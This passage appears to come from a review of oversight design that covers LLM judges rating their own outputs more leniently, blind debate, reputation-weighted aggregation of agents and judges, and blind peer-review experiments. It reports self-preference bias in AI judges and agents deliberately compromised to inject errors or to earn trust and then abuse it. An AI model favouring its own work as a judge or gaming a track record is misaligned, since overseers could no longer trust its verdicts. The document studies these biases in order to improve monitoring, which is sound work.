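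In the coding tasks, the bias seems to require both that the model wrote the patch and that the patch appears in the model's own earlier turn. Models separated their own patches almost perfectly in a fresh conversation, even though their style was just as recognisable there. The bias was also much weaker when Khullar and colleagues put another model's patch in the judge's earlier turn. Claude Sonnet 4 achieved an AUROC of 0.99 when it rated GPT-5's patches this way.

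The bias is easy to miss because developers often test a judge on a fixed set of examples by people or other models, and a judge that passes such a test may do worse on its own output. The results for other tasks were more mixed. The models also underrated the risk of some computer actions that they had not chosen themselves. But when they rated the harmfulness of ready-made essays on ethical questions, seven of the ten models were harsher on average when the essay appeared as their own.

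The remedy is to copy the action, along with whatever part of the transcript the judge needs, into a fresh conversation. Unlike hiding a track record, this need not deprive the judge of any information about the action. It takes more computation than asking a follow-up question in the original conversation, which can reuse calculations the model has already done. Khullar and colleagues tested short, simple tasks, so it is unclear how large the effect would be for an agent that has worked on a project for hours.

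### Debates without names

Choi and colleagues measured the effect on multi-agent debate of removing the labels that identify earlier answers as the model's own or a peer's. In their main experiments, five copies of the same model answered a question, and each copy then read one peer's answer and answered again. The standard prompt introduced one answer as "your most recent opinion" and the other as another agent's. The blind prompt presented both as opinions from agents, in random order.

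Choi and colleagues looked at the cases where a model and its peer had disagreed. *Conformity* is the share of these cases in which the model adopts the peer's answer, and *obstinacy* is the share in which it keeps its own. The two can add up to less than 100% because the model may switch to a third answer.

Conformity minus obstinacy gives a gap that is positive when a model tends to follow its peer. The gap alone doesn't reveal a bias, since the model may have had good reason to find the peer's answer more plausible. Choi and colleagues therefore used a simple model of belief to divide the gap into two parts. Each agent has a certain amount of belief in each possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total. Reading an answer adds to the belief in it, by an amount that may depend on whether the answer is the agent's own or a peer's. The gap is then

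gap = [(belief in peer's answer − belief in own answer) + (weight on peer − weight on self)] ÷ total belief after reading

The first difference reflects what the agent already believed about the answers, and the second reflects only who gave them. Suppose an agent has 5 units of belief in its own answer and 3 in its peer's. Without labels, it adds a weight of 3 to each answer, for totals of 8 and 6, so it usually keeps its own. With labels, it adds a weight of 1 to its own answer and 5 to its peer's, for totals of 6 and 8, so it usually switches, even though the answers are the same.

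Removing the labels makes the second difference zero. If the agents are copies of one model, the first should also average zero, because a peer's answer is no more likely to be plausible than the agent's own. The blind gap should therefore be close to zero, and in most cases it was. On medical exam questions, Qwen-32B adopted its peer's answer in 80% of disagreements and kept its own in 19%, a gap of 0.608. Without labels, the figures were 51% and 49%, a gap of 0.024.

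Choi and colleagues tested five models on four sets of questions. In 18 of the 20 combinations, the labels moved the model towards its peer, and in the other two they moved it towards itself. This looks like the reverse of self-preference, but the task was different, because the models were revising an answer after seeing disagreement and the prompt told them to consider the other agents' opinions. Removing the labels did not always bring the gap close to zero. Llama-8B's gap on the medical questions went from 0.151 with labels to −0.157 without them, so it then leaned about as far towards its own answers as it had leaned towards its peer's.

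One of their examples shows how a label can override an argument. The question was about a baby with persistent diarrhoea after a stomach infection. Llama-8B had correctly chosen a temporary lack of lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar. In the labeled debate, it worked through the options and reached the same answer, then cited the other agent's opinion and switched to fructose intolerance. In the blind debate, it compared the two explanations and kept its answer.

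The more important question is whether blind debates end in better answers. For Qwen-32B on the medical questions, removing the labels reduced the rate of switching from a right answer to a peer's wrong one by 64.3%, and the rate of switching from a wrong answer to a peer's right one by only 14.9%. Choi and colleagues take this as a sign of a more trustworthy debate. But these are percentages of different starting rates, which makes them hard to compare. If models had abandoned right answers 21% of the time and accepted corrections 90% of the time, both rates would have fallen by about 13 percentage points, and the gains and losses would have cancelled out. (Qwen-32B's rates were probably closer together than that, since it followed its peer so often.)

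Accuracy hardly changed for any of the three models that Choi and colleagues compared on this measure, and they offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose every copy of a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly. A peer's answer is then also 70% likely to be right, so on average it adds belief to the right and wrong answers in the same 70:30 proportion that the agent started with. The expected chance of a right answer stays at 70%, whatever weights the agent gives to itself and its peer. Biased weights make the debate less stable without lowering its average accuracy.

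The argument assumes that an agent treats each answer as a vote and learns nothing from the reasoning behind it. If agents could recognise a better argument, debate might improve accuracy, and blinding might then help or hurt. Choi and colleagues looked at five questions on which Llama-8B kept a right answer in the labeled debate but lost it in the blind one. In four, the blind agent had weighed all the opinions equally and settled on a wrong answer.

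### Whether blinding wastes expertise

The mathematical argument also assumes the agents are equally reliable. If some are better than others, blinding discards useful information. Choi and colleagues accept that identity can be useful when it reflects real differences in expertise. They tried to measure the loss from blinding by giving copies of Qwen-7B different roles, including "Doctor" and a general "Assistant", and having them debate the medical questions.

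| Role of the peer | Conformity with labels | Conformity without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 52% | 35% |
| Assistant | 64% | 43% |

Conformity to each fell by a third, and Choi and colleagues conclude that blinding did not reduce deference to the expert in particular. But the Doctor was the same model instructed to act as a doctor, and on its own it answered about 80% of the questions correctly, as did the Assistant. Agents had no reason to trust the Doctor more, so hiding its identity could not have deprived them of useful information. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing larger differences in expertise.

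The test has two further weaknesses. The standard prompt that Choi and colleagues published presents a peer's answer only as another agent's opinion and doesn't mention the peer's role. If this test used the same prompt, the agents never knew which peer was the Doctor, even in the labeled debates. The sample may also have been very small. The percentages fit totals of 23 cases for the Doctor and 14 for the Assistant, although multiples of those totals would also fit.

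Their model of belief can show what a real difference would be worth. Suppose the Doctor is right 90% of the time and the Assistant 60%. Each starts with 10 units of belief, divided between right and wrong in those proportions, and adds 4 more after reading both answers. The average chances of a right answer after one round would be:

| How the agents divide the 4 units | Doctor | Assistant | Average |
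|---|---|---|---|
| Equally, because they are blind | 86% | 64% | 75% |
| All to the Doctor's answer | 90% | 69% | 79% |
| All to the Assistant's answer | 81% | 60% | 71% |

Blind agents do no better on average than they did before the debate, because the Assistant's gain equals the Doctor's loss. Trusting the right agent adds about 4 percentage points, and trusting the wrong one subtracts the same amount. The agents can't tell from a role name whether they are trusting the right one, but they could from a record of how often each agent has been right.

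## Systems that weight sources by past performance

A program can keep a record of how often each agent has been right and give the more reliable agents more weight when it combines their answers. The weighting is simple arithmetic, but building the record is harder because most outputs that need an overseer have no answer key, so the program has to work out for itself which past answers were right.

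A system can keep track records for sources or for judges. A judge's record helps determine how much to trust its verdicts, and it can be used without knowing who wrote the output, so it is compatible with fully blind evaluation. Much the same mathematics applies to both kinds of record, because a verdict is also an answer that may be wrong.

### Reliability without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the classic method for medical records, where nobody may know a patient's true response. It needs several sources that label the same items. For each source it estimates an *error table*, which gives the chance of each answer for each possible truth. If a source marks summaries as sound or flawed, its table has four entries: how often it calls a sound summary sound or flawed, and how often it calls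 a flawed summary sound or flawed. The steps are:

1. Guess the true label of every item, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and work out each source's error table.
3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability of each label for every item, which gives more weight to sources with fewer errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the numbers stop changing.

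Suppose models X, Y and Z each mark the same 100 summaries. For simplicity, assume that half the summaries are flawed and that each model errs equally often in both directions, so a single error rate can replace its table. All three models agree on 51 summaries. X disagrees with the other two on 11, Y on 15 and Z on 23.

If the majority is always right, X is right 89% of the time, Y 85% and Z 77%. The method uses these figures to recalculate how likely the majority is to be right in each case. When X disagrees with Y and Z, for example, the odds in favour of X are 89/11 × 15/85 × 23/77, or about 0.43, so the majority has a 70% chance of being right. Weighting each summary by these new probabilities changes the estimated accuracies to 88%, 82% and 72%. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure", and here it takes about 30 rounds to settle at 90%, 80% and 70%.

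| Who disagrees | Summaries | Chance that the majority is right, first round | Chance after the estimates settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 51 | 99% | 99% |
| X alone | 11 | 70% | 51% |
| Y alone | 15 | 83% | 84% |
| Z alone | 23 | 93% | 94% |

The counts in this example are what models with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% would produce on average if their errors were independent, so the method has recovered the true accuracies without using an answer key.

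It can do this because accurate sources agree with one another more often than inaccurate ones do. For two models with independent errors,

2 × agreement rate − 1 = (2 × accuracy of one − 1) × (2 × accuracy of the other − 1)

X and Y agree on 74 summaries, X and Z on 66, and Y and Z on 62. Solving these three equations for the three unknown accuracies again gives 90%, 80% and 70%. The equations also have a second solution, in which the models are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, and ruling it out requires assuming that sources are right more often than not. Two models would give only one equation, which is not enough to distinguish a good source from a bad one.

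In this example, weighting the votes produces the same verdicts as a plain majority vote. When X disagrees with Y and Z, the chance that Y and Z are right falls to 51%, but X would have to be right slightly more than 90% of the time to outvote them. The developer does learn from the weights that 11 of the verdicts are close to coin tosses, which is useful if someone can check them.

### Sources that make the same mistakes

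The method relies heavily on the assumption that sources make independent errors. Suppose that Y and Z are copies of one model and always give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time, while X is right 90% of the time. X now disagrees with them on 34 summaries, and the majority sides with the copies every time. The method therefore estimates that Y and Z are always right and that X is right 66% of the time. Repeating the steps changes nothing, because the method can't distinguish sources that always agree from sources that are always right. The combined labels are right 70% of the time, while X's labels alone would be right 90% of the time.

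A small audit would expose the mistake, because an auditor who checked the 34 disagreements would find X right in 27 of them. No one could detect the mistake from the agreement rates alone.

LLM judges have a lot in common even when their answers aren't identical. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, point to overlapping training text, similar preference training and shared norms of style, and warn that judges can agree for the same wrong reason, which they call "correlation collapse". In one of their tests, the majority of 17 judges disagreed with the benchmark's preferred answer on 34% of comparisons from Chatbot Arena. In the half of the comparisons where Dawid–Skene was least uncertain, the majority was still wrong 22% of the time. Ba and colleagues reduced this to 19.5% with a score that also considers how well each judge's confidence fits the other judges'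 responses, and how much verdicts depend on details such as the order of the answers. Some of the remaining errors may come from the benchmark, since people disagree about which answer they prefer.

### A running count of successes and failures

When outcomes do become known, for example through audits, a record can be a simple count. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed such a count for electronic commerce. After *s* successes and *f* failures,

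expected reliability = (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2)

The formula in effect starts every source with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. A new source has an expected reliability of 50%, which rises to 67% after one success. A source with 18 successes and 2 failures is at 19/22, or 86%. The name comes from the beta distribution, which describes how likely each possible success rate is given the counts. The same formula gave the earlier estimate of a 1 in 42 chance of a flaw after 40 clean audits.

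ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out that this model treats a source's chance of success as fixed over time. That is a poor assumption for an AI model that a developer can update under the same name. A source with 90 successes and 10 failures has an expected reliability of 89%. If the developer replaces it with a version that is right half the time, the score will take about 98 more tasks to fall to 70%. A moving average in which each new result makes up 15% of the score would fall that far in about five tasks. But such a score is only about as precise as an average over 12 tasks, so it will often drop because of bad luck when the source hasn't become less reliable.

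A system must also convert its reliability estimates into weights. Under Bayes' rule, each independent answer multiplies the odds by accuracy/(1 − accuracy), so if votes are to be added, each should be weighted by the logarithm of that ratio. A source that is right 90% of the time then gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, a ratio of more than five to one. The more obvious rule, making weights proportional to expected reliability, gives the better source too little influence, only 1.5 times that of the weaker one. A source that is right half the time should get no weight, but the proportional rule gives it more than half the weight of the 90% source.

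### Weighting the judges

The gain from weighting a panel's judges unequally depends on how much the judges differ. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) analysed this for judges that rate outputs on a scale, without human labels. The method assumes that every output has a hidden quality. It estimates how generous each judge is and how closely that judge's ratings follow the hidden quality, then re-estimates the qualities and repeats, much as Dawid–Skene does. A judge that rates at random ends up with almost no influence.

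A plain average loses a fixed amount of accuracy by treating unequal judges as equal. A weighted average avoids that loss but has to estimate the weights, and errors in those estimates cost an amount that shrinks in proportion to the number of outputs rated. Weighting overtakes the plain average when

number of outputs > estimation cost for a single output / accuracy the plain average loses

Ahn shows that, when judges differ only slightly in reliability, the number of outputs needed before weighting beats a plain average is inversely proportional to the square of those differences. A panel whose judges differ half as much as another's therefore needs about four times as many outputs. In simulations with five judges and 25 outputs, AGORA beat the plain average in at least 93% of trials when the standard deviation of the judges' reliabilities was at least 26% of their mean.

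The gains with real judges were consistent but modest. Ahn drew 100 panels of five models from a pool of ten and used rank correlation to measure how well each method's scores matched human ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the method ranked the outputs in the same order as people did.

| Outputs rated | Number | Plain average | Dawid–Skene | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 50 | 0.518 | 0.514 | 0.545 |
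| News summaries | 1,600 | 0.543 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| Dialogue responses | 50 | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.728 |
| Dialogue responses | 360 | 0.703 | 0.717 | 0.729 |
| Translations | 50 | 0.441 | 0.420 | 0.450 |
| Translations | 19,725 | 0.434 | 0.438 | 0.439 |

Dawid–Skene did worse than the plain average on all three kinds of task with 50 outputs, but better with the full sets. On a five-point scale, it must estimate 20 probabilities for each judge, which is too many to learn from 50 ratings. AGORA estimates about five numbers per judge, because it uses the fact that a 4 lies between a 3 and a 5.

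A much simpler rule, which drops the judge that agrees least with the others and averages the rest, achieved about three-quarters of AGORA's gain on news summaries and slightly outperformed AGORA on the 50 translations. Neither rule can correct a bias that all the judges share, and Ahn advises against replacing human evaluation with AGORA when the stakes are high.

Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, argues against dropping judges when a developer has some labelled examples. Li used four benchmarks in which judges choose the better of two answers, with panels of 38 to 174 judges. Li measured each judge's accuracy on half the examples and tested the panel on the other half. Votes were weighted by the logarithmic rule, using the same counts as Beta reputation, so a judge with no record had no influence. Li then compared the full panel with its three, five or ten most accurate judges.

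Small panels picked the better answer more often than the full panel did. On the benchmark JudgeBench, the top three judges were right 80% of the time and the full panel of 38 was right 74% of the time. The full panel was also badly overconfident, because the formula treats the judges' errors as independent when they overlap. Li measured this with the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. The full panel's loss was 1.22, worse than the 0.69 it would have received for answering "50%" every time.

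Li then added a calibration step, which fits a curve that converts the panel's stated probabilities into ones that match how often it is right. This reversed the order, with the full panel's loss on JudgeBench falling to 0.016, against 0.019 for the top five. The full panel also beat the top five on the other three benchmarks. The one exception among Li's main comparisons was the LLMBar benchmark, where the ten best judges did about as well as all 53.

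The calibrated figures are hard to reconcile with the uncalibrated ones. An average loss of 0.016 requires the panel to give the correct answer a probability above 50% in at least 97% of cases, yet before calibration it was right in 74%. Rescaling a panel's probabilities can't normally correct that many wrong verdicts. It could if the correct answer had the same label in nearly every pair, because the calibration curve could then favor that label almost regardless of the judges' verdicts. The results for plain majority voting also fit this explanation. It was right 70% of the time on JudgeBench and 90% on another benchmark, RewardBench, but after calibration its losses were nearly equal, at 0.023 and 0.020. Until someone repeats the comparison with balanced labels, it gives only weak support for keeping every judge.

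Li's theoretical argument doesn't depend on those figures. It is close to Good's theorem, and says that if a system knows how reliable each judge is, another judge's vote cannot make its best probabilities worse on average. Even a judge that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, because the system can reverse its verdicts. In practice, the system has to learn these reliabilities from a limited number of labels, and if a judge's reliability is close to 50%, a small error in the estimate can lead the system to reverse votes it should have kept.

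### Weighting the sources

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, applied the idea to the models that produce the answers. Each agent in a team starts with a credibility score, for example 0.5. After the team has answered a question, a judge rates the answer from −1 to 1, and the system estimates how much each agent contributed to it. Then

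new score = old score × (1 + learning rate × contribution × rating)

With a learning rate of 0.1, an agent's score of 0.5 falls to 0.48 if the agent contributed 40% of a completely wrong answer, and to 0.495 if it contributed 10%.

In the main tests, three of the five agents had instructions to introduce errors. The system gave the scores to a coordinator, an LLM that read all the agents' answers and wrote the final one. On mathematics and statistics questions, this raised accuracy by 5.5 to 25.5 percentage points over the same coordinator without the scores. In another version, the agents worked alone and a formula used the scores to select an answer. This raised accuracy by 2 to 6 points, but the two versions differ in too many ways to show which use of the scores is better.

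A plain majority vote still beat the credibility scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, which Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute to errors in estimating the agents' contributions. The scores also depended heavily on the judge. When a 3-billion-parameter model replaced GPT-4o mini as the judge, one team's accuracy on these problems fell by 54%. On programming tasks, even GPT-4o mini often rewarded code that didn't work, and the weighted teams did no better than a single agent. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that if a judge is strong enough to score agents reliably, it might be better to have it answer the questions itself.

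*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed comparison of such methods. The researchers had teams of ten agents, drawn from seven models, answer 100 tasks each in mathematics (the MATH benchmark), programming (HumanEval Pro) and labelling the emotions in short texts (GoEmotions). Every method used the same saved answers, so only the way of combining them differed. Five of the methods, including Beta reputation and a moving average, used the agents' past performance. After a warm-up period, each of these five selected the seven agents with the best records and weighted their answers by those records. As controls, the researchers gave equal votes to all ten agents or to seven chosen at random.

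MiniRep, their own system, also uses history, but it assesses the answers to the current task before combining them. A good record alone offers no protection against an agent that earns trust and then abuses it. The table gives average scores, in percent, when no agent was compromised.

| Measure | Equal vote, all ten | Equal vote, random seven | Five history-based methods | MiniRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
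| MATH, accuracy | 59.25 | 56.25 | 51.75 to 56.00 | 66.75 |
| HumanEval Pro, programs that pass all tests | 79.50 | 78.75 | 76.50 to 77.50 | 77.75 |
| GoEmotions, all labels right | 18.50 | 17.50 | 17.75 to 21.50 | 21.75 |
| GoEmotions, partial credit | 36.42 | 33.63 | 35.32 to 35.89 | 34.42 |

MiniRep was well ahead on MATH, but it did worse than equal voting on programming and on the partial-credit measure. Equal voting was the best alternative to MiniRep on three of the four measures, so track records alone added little. On MATH and HumanEval Pro, choosing seven agents by their records gave worse results than choosing seven at random.

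One likely reason is that the records were poor. A model with 1.5 billion parameters produced them by estimating whether each answer was right, without access to the answer key. The weights may also have been too close to equal, since this test's version of Beta reputation used the proportional rule. As the example with X, Y and Z showed, even perfect records change few verdicts when the sources are of similar quality.

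Records mattered far more when three of the ten agents were compromised. Equal voting fell to 43.75% on MATH and 51.75% on HumanEval Pro. On MATH, MiniRep scored 61.95% and the next best method, Beta reputation, scored 54.37%. On HumanEval Pro, MiniRep scored 78.15% and EigenTrust, a history-based method, scored 77.92%. This fits Ahn's analysis, because deliberately wrong agents make the differences in reliability much larger.

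MiniRep's lead on MATH can't be attributed to its use of history, because it was also the only method that assessed the current answers before combining them. Zhang and colleagues compared whole systems and didn't test these two features separately. They also report no tests of statistical significance.

MiniRep addresses shared mistakes by limiting the combined weight of agents that run on the same model. Three equally weighted copies together get at most 1.11 times the weight of one. In the earlier example, such a limit would have kept Y and Z from counting as two witnesses. The limit requires information about which agents share a model, but a code for each model would work as well as its name.

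### Keeping the record away from the judge

These systems differ in what they rate, where the record comes from and what applies it.

| Study | What it rates | Where the record comes from | What applies the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebrahimi and colleagues | Sources | An LLM judge's ratings | A formula, or an LLM that reads the scores |
| Zhang and colleagues | Sources | A small model's estimates and agreement among agents | A formula |
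| Li | Judges | Labelled examples | A formula |
| Ahn | Judges | Agreement among judges | A formula |

For an overseer of AI outputs, the most important difference between these systems is whether a formula or the judge applies the weight. If a formula applies it after the judge has finished, the judge can stay blind while the system still uses the track record. In MiniRep, the small model that assesses each answer receives no agent or model identifiers, and a separate program then looks up the agent's history and adjusts the weight of its answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues' coordinator, by contrast, reads the scores and decides how to use them. This makes it a source-aware judge, and nothing guarantees that it will weight a score of 0.4 correctly.

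This divides the work as a forensic laboratory and a court do, except that a program supplies the prior odds. A developer can also rerun the formula with equal weights to see which decisions the track record changed. That is much harder when an LLM has already factored the track record into its verdict.

The separation has to cover more than names. MiniRep's small model is given the number of agents that gave the same answer, and the system then combines the model's estimate with a second score based largely on that agreement. If several agents repeat one mistake, their agreement can count twice in favour of that mistake, much as a confession can count twice when both the fingerprint examiner and the jury hear of it.

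A weighting formula is less useful when the record describes a source's usual faults, because a weight applied after the judgment can't prompt the judge to look for an omitted trial. A developer could get part of the benefit of showing judges the record by having every judge check for omitted trials, whichever model wrote the summary.

Blinding the judge also doesn't remove its biases from a track record built on its own verdicts. Suppose sources P and Q each produce sound outputs 80% of the time. The judge passes every sound output and catches every flawed output from Q, but it passes 30% of P's flawed outputs because it is biased towards P's style. P's recorded success rate will settle at 86% and Q's at 80%. Under the logarithmic rule, P then gets about 31% more weight than Q, although the two are equally reliable and the judge never saw a name. The bias therefore helps P twice, first in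 the verdicts and then through the record. A developer can prevent the second effect by building the record from audits, or from the verdicts of a judge without that bias.

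## Experiments on human judges who know the source

None of the experiments that swapped source labels for LLM judges tested whether true labels make a judge's scores more accurate. Researchers have tested this on people, mostly in peer review, where experts decide which papers a journal or conference should accept. Reviewers' decisions can't be checked against known correct answers, but how papers fare in the following years provides some evidence of which ones were good.

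### Reviewers with and without names

*What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?* (Uchida, 2025) reports an experiment at Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference. In late 2019, 245 reviewers scored 657 submissions from 1 to 10, reading only a title, a 300-word description and a two-page summary of each. Uchida randomly chose which reviewers would also see the authors' names, and assigned each submission to two who saw them and two who didn't. Five years later, Uchida looked up how often each paper had been cited and whether a journal had published it.

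| Applicant | Average score with names | Average score without names |
|---|---|---|
| Past the student stage | 6.26 | 5.92 |
| Student | 5.73 | 5.74 |
| At a top-20 institution | 6.41 | 6.12 |
| At a lower-ranked institution | 5.62 | 5.59 |

Reviewers who saw names scored established applicants about 0.3 points higher, while their scores for other applicants hardly changed. If the conference had used only these reviewers' scores, students would have been 12 percentage points less likely than other applicants to get in. With only blind scores, the difference would have been about 1 percentage point. The evidence is stronger for the student gap than for the institution gap.

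Seeing names changed the reviewers' scores but did not make the scores better predictors of citations or publication. A paper that ranked 10 percentiles higher in the scores ranked 2.6 percentiles higher in citations on average, whether or not the reviewers saw names. For publication, weighted by the standing of the journal, the figures were 2.2 percentiles for blind scores and 1.8 for non-blind scores, a difference too small to show which predicted better.

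Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, partly because researchers may cite a paper for its famous author. But this bias should have favoured the reviewers who saw names, and they still had no advantage. Uchida also checked whether acceptance had raised citations by comparing papers just above and just below the cutoff, and found no significant effect.

The experiment could have missed a moderate loss from blinding. Uchida rules out an average loss of more than 5 citations per accepted paper, when the average submission had about 26. But blinding changed which paper was accepted for only 30% of places, so an average loss of 5 citations would mean that replacements had, on average, about 17 fewer citations than the papers they displaced.

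Some blind reviewers may have known who the authors were, but 83% of the submissions were not online at the time, and the results for those submissions were similar. When blind reviewers guessed an author, they were usually wrong.

Pleskac and colleagues (2025), in *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, got a similar result with 530 submissions to another conference. Ratings predicted eventual publication and the judged quality of posters about equally well whether or not reviewers saw names. Names again changed who did well. Reviewers who saw them favoured papers with senior coauthors and rated papers by Asian first authors lower than those by White first authors. Male first authors received slightly higher ratings under both systems, and their advantage was larger when reviewers didn't see names.

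### How much depends on which reviewers a paper gets

Pleskac and colleagues found an overlap of only 40% among the submissions rated highest under each system. The lists in Uchida's experiment shared 70% of their papers, but two lists drawn at random would have shared 61%, because the conference accepted 61% of submissions.

Names explain little of this disagreement. Uchida estimates that the quirks of individual reviewers account for about 25 of the 30 percentage points that changed. The scores of two reviewers who saw the names correlated at only 0.26, barely more than the 0.23 for two blind reviewers.

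Extra reviewers would help more. If any two reviewers' scores correlate at *r*, the average of *k* reviewers correlates with the average of another *k* at

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* at 0.25, this gives 0.40 for two reviewers and 0.73 for eight. A conference that wants steadier decisions should therefore care more about how many reviewers it uses than whether they see names. The same is true of LLM judges to the extent that their errors are independent, but often they aren't.

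### One manuscript with a famous name, an unknown name or none

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, tested a much starker contrast between authors. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002 and had 54,000 citations, had written a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher who had 42. A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review the manuscript, which showed only Smith's name, only Inoua's name or neither. Both men had written the paper, so none of the labels was false.

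In the main comparison, the invitation gave no name, and reviewers saw one only after agreeing to review. They made these recommendations:

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Reject | Accept or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |

Reviewers' odds of recommending rejection were about 6.5 times as high when the paper carried Inoua's name as when it carried Smith's. Smith's name helped the paper and Inoua's hurt it, whereas at Cosyne, showing names mostly helped established applicants and did little harm to the rest.

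Nobody knows what rating the paper deserved, so the experiment can't show which reviewers were most accurate. A Nobel laureate's papers may well be better than average, so a reviewer who is unsure about a paper has some reason to consider who wrote it. But Smith's name also raised ratings on all six of the journal's standard questions, including whether the figures and tables were appropriate, which reviewers could check by looking at them. Huber and colleagues compare the result to the *halo effect*, in which a good impression of someone in one respect raises ratings in others.

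Huber and colleagues used only one paper, and the filename experiment showed that a label's effect on one document can be much larger than its average effect. But an experiment by Kanu Okike and colleagues, described in Henry's *Study: Peer Reviewers Swayed by Prestige*, found an effect in the same direction with a mock submission to an orthopaedic surgery journal. Reviewers were more likely to recommend the submission when it carried the names of distinguished authors than when it was anonymous.

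Names also affected who agreed to review. When the invitation named Smith, 38.5% of the researchers who replied said yes, compared with 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. Those who agreed after seeing Inoua's name were more lenient than reviewers whose invitation named nobody. As a result, Inoua's disadvantage compared with fully anonymous review was no longer statistically significant. A developer can avoid this complication by assigning outputs to judges at random instead of letting judges choose what they review.

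### Why the names did not help

Seeing the names brought no measurable improvement, although reviewers had a lot to gain from it. By Good's theorem, reviewers who used the names correctly should have expected to do at least as well as blind reviewers. When two reviewers' scores correlate at only 0.25, and if their disagreement is error rather than taste, a reviewer should give no more than about a quarter of the weight to their own reading and the rest to what is known about the source.

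One possible reason is that the reviewers' beliefs about authors were wrong. In a second experiment at the same conference in 2024, Uchida asked reviewers to predict how submissions would fare. They expected student papers to receive about 5 fewer citations than other papers with similar content. Among the papers from the first experiment, the actual gap was about 0.5 citations, and student papers were somewhat more likely to have been published. The evidence is only suggestive, because the predicted and actual gaps come from different years and did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

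If the problem is that judges hold wrong beliefs about sources, an overseer of AI systems should use measured error rates instead of model names. An overseer who wrongly believes that checkpoint B is nearly as good as checkpoint A would judge better with the audited error rates. Reading the outputs more skillfully would not help, because the mistake is in what the overseer believed about the checkpoints beforehand.

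Another possibility is that the names added little to what reviewers could learn from the summaries. Papers from lower-ranked institutions received about 12 fewer citations than those from top-20 institutions, after Uchida adjusted for other author traits and subfield, so an institution's rank was a sign of quality. But the gap shrank to about 2 citations once Uchida also adjusted for the content of the submissions, as measured by the blind scores. A reviewer who had read the summary well would therefore have gained almost nothing from knowing the institution's rank.

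This account is plausible but unproven. The estimate of 2 citations is uncertain enough that the true gap could be about 12. The adjustment also estimates the average rating that many blind reviewers would give the content, which no single reviewer can observe. Someone who had misread a summary could still have benefited from knowing its source.

If this explanation holds for AI, even an accurate track record would be redundant when the judge can see an output's quality in the text, and hiding the source would do no harm. The record would still matter for omissions the judge can't see, such as a trial left out of a medical summary.

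Uchida's estimates suggest that reviewers marked students down mainly because they had aims other than picking the best papers. After the adjustment for content, students scored 0.28 points lower than other applicants when reviewers saw names. Mistaken beliefs about quality lowered students' scores by about 0.13 points and other aims lowered them by about 0.33, while smaller factors raised them. The main other aim was to choose engaging speakers, and reviewers expected students to give duller talks. That expectation may also have been mistaken, since author characteristics did not predict the quality of accepted talks in the experiment by Pleskac and colleagues.

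An overseer of AI outputs can also have aims other than judging them accurately. An employee who knows that a checkpoint is the company's next product may think about the release date while deciding whether its summary is accurate. A better estimate of the checkpoint's error rate would not prevent this. The developer could hide the source from that employee and have someone else weigh the release date openly.

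None of these experiments gave judges a measured track record. A researcher's name, much like a model's name, reminds reviewers of whatever they have heard, and few reviewers will have checked an author's earlier predictions or counted the errors. A developer, however, can audit hundreds of outputs from one checkpoint and give the overseer the result. The experiments are good evidence against showing names on the assumption that judges will interpret them correctly, but much weaker evidence against using audited error rates.

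### Code review at Google

Reviewers inside a company often know the author personally and can ask them about the work. Murphy-Hill and Cheng (2022), in *The Pushback Effects of Race, Ethnicity, Gender, and Age in Code Review*, found that the amount of pushback Google engineers received varied with their gender, race or ethnicity, and age. They estimated that the extra pushback took up more than 1,000 hours of engineers' time a day.

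In *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*, Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues (2022) tested the effects of hiding the code author's name from reviewers. They built a browser extension that hid the name, and 300 Google engineers used it in 5,217 reviews. Another 95 engineers reviewed code as usual.

In ordinary reviews, reviewers correctly identified the author 77% of the time even though the name was hidden. The most common clues were the part of the code being changed and the nature of the change, and authors also often contacted their reviewers. But in *readability review*, where a randomly assigned engineer checks that code follows good practice in its programming language, reviewers identified the author only 5% of the time.

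Murphy-Hill and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in time spent on reviews. They also used *rollbacks*, where engineers later undid a change, as a sign that a review had missed something. Changes approved under anonymous review were no more likely to be rolled back than changes the same engineers approved just before or after the study.

These results are reassuring, but they are weaker evidence about blind judging than the number of reviews suggests. Across both kinds of review, in only about 31% of the cases where reviewers answered the question did they not know who the author was. In the rest, the study compares reviewers who could see a name with reviewers who had worked it out. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also did not test whether hiding names reduced bias.

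The engineers reported both gains and losses. About a third of those who described the main benefit said their reviews became more thorough because they could no longer rely on the author's expertise. One wrote that uncertainty about the author's expertise "made me pay more attention to the content". This is close to the worry that an overseer who knows the source will ignore alarms about one they trust, though the evidence here is self-reported.

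The most common complaint was the loss of context, which came up in 48% of the answers about drawbacks. Reviewers wanted to know why the author was making the change, how urgent it was, how well the author knew that part of the code, and what time zone they worked in. In another 21% of the answers, reviewers said anonymity made it harder to settle a question quickly in conversation. After the study, 36% of the reviewers thought anonymous review had slowed them down, although the measured review times did not show a slowdown.

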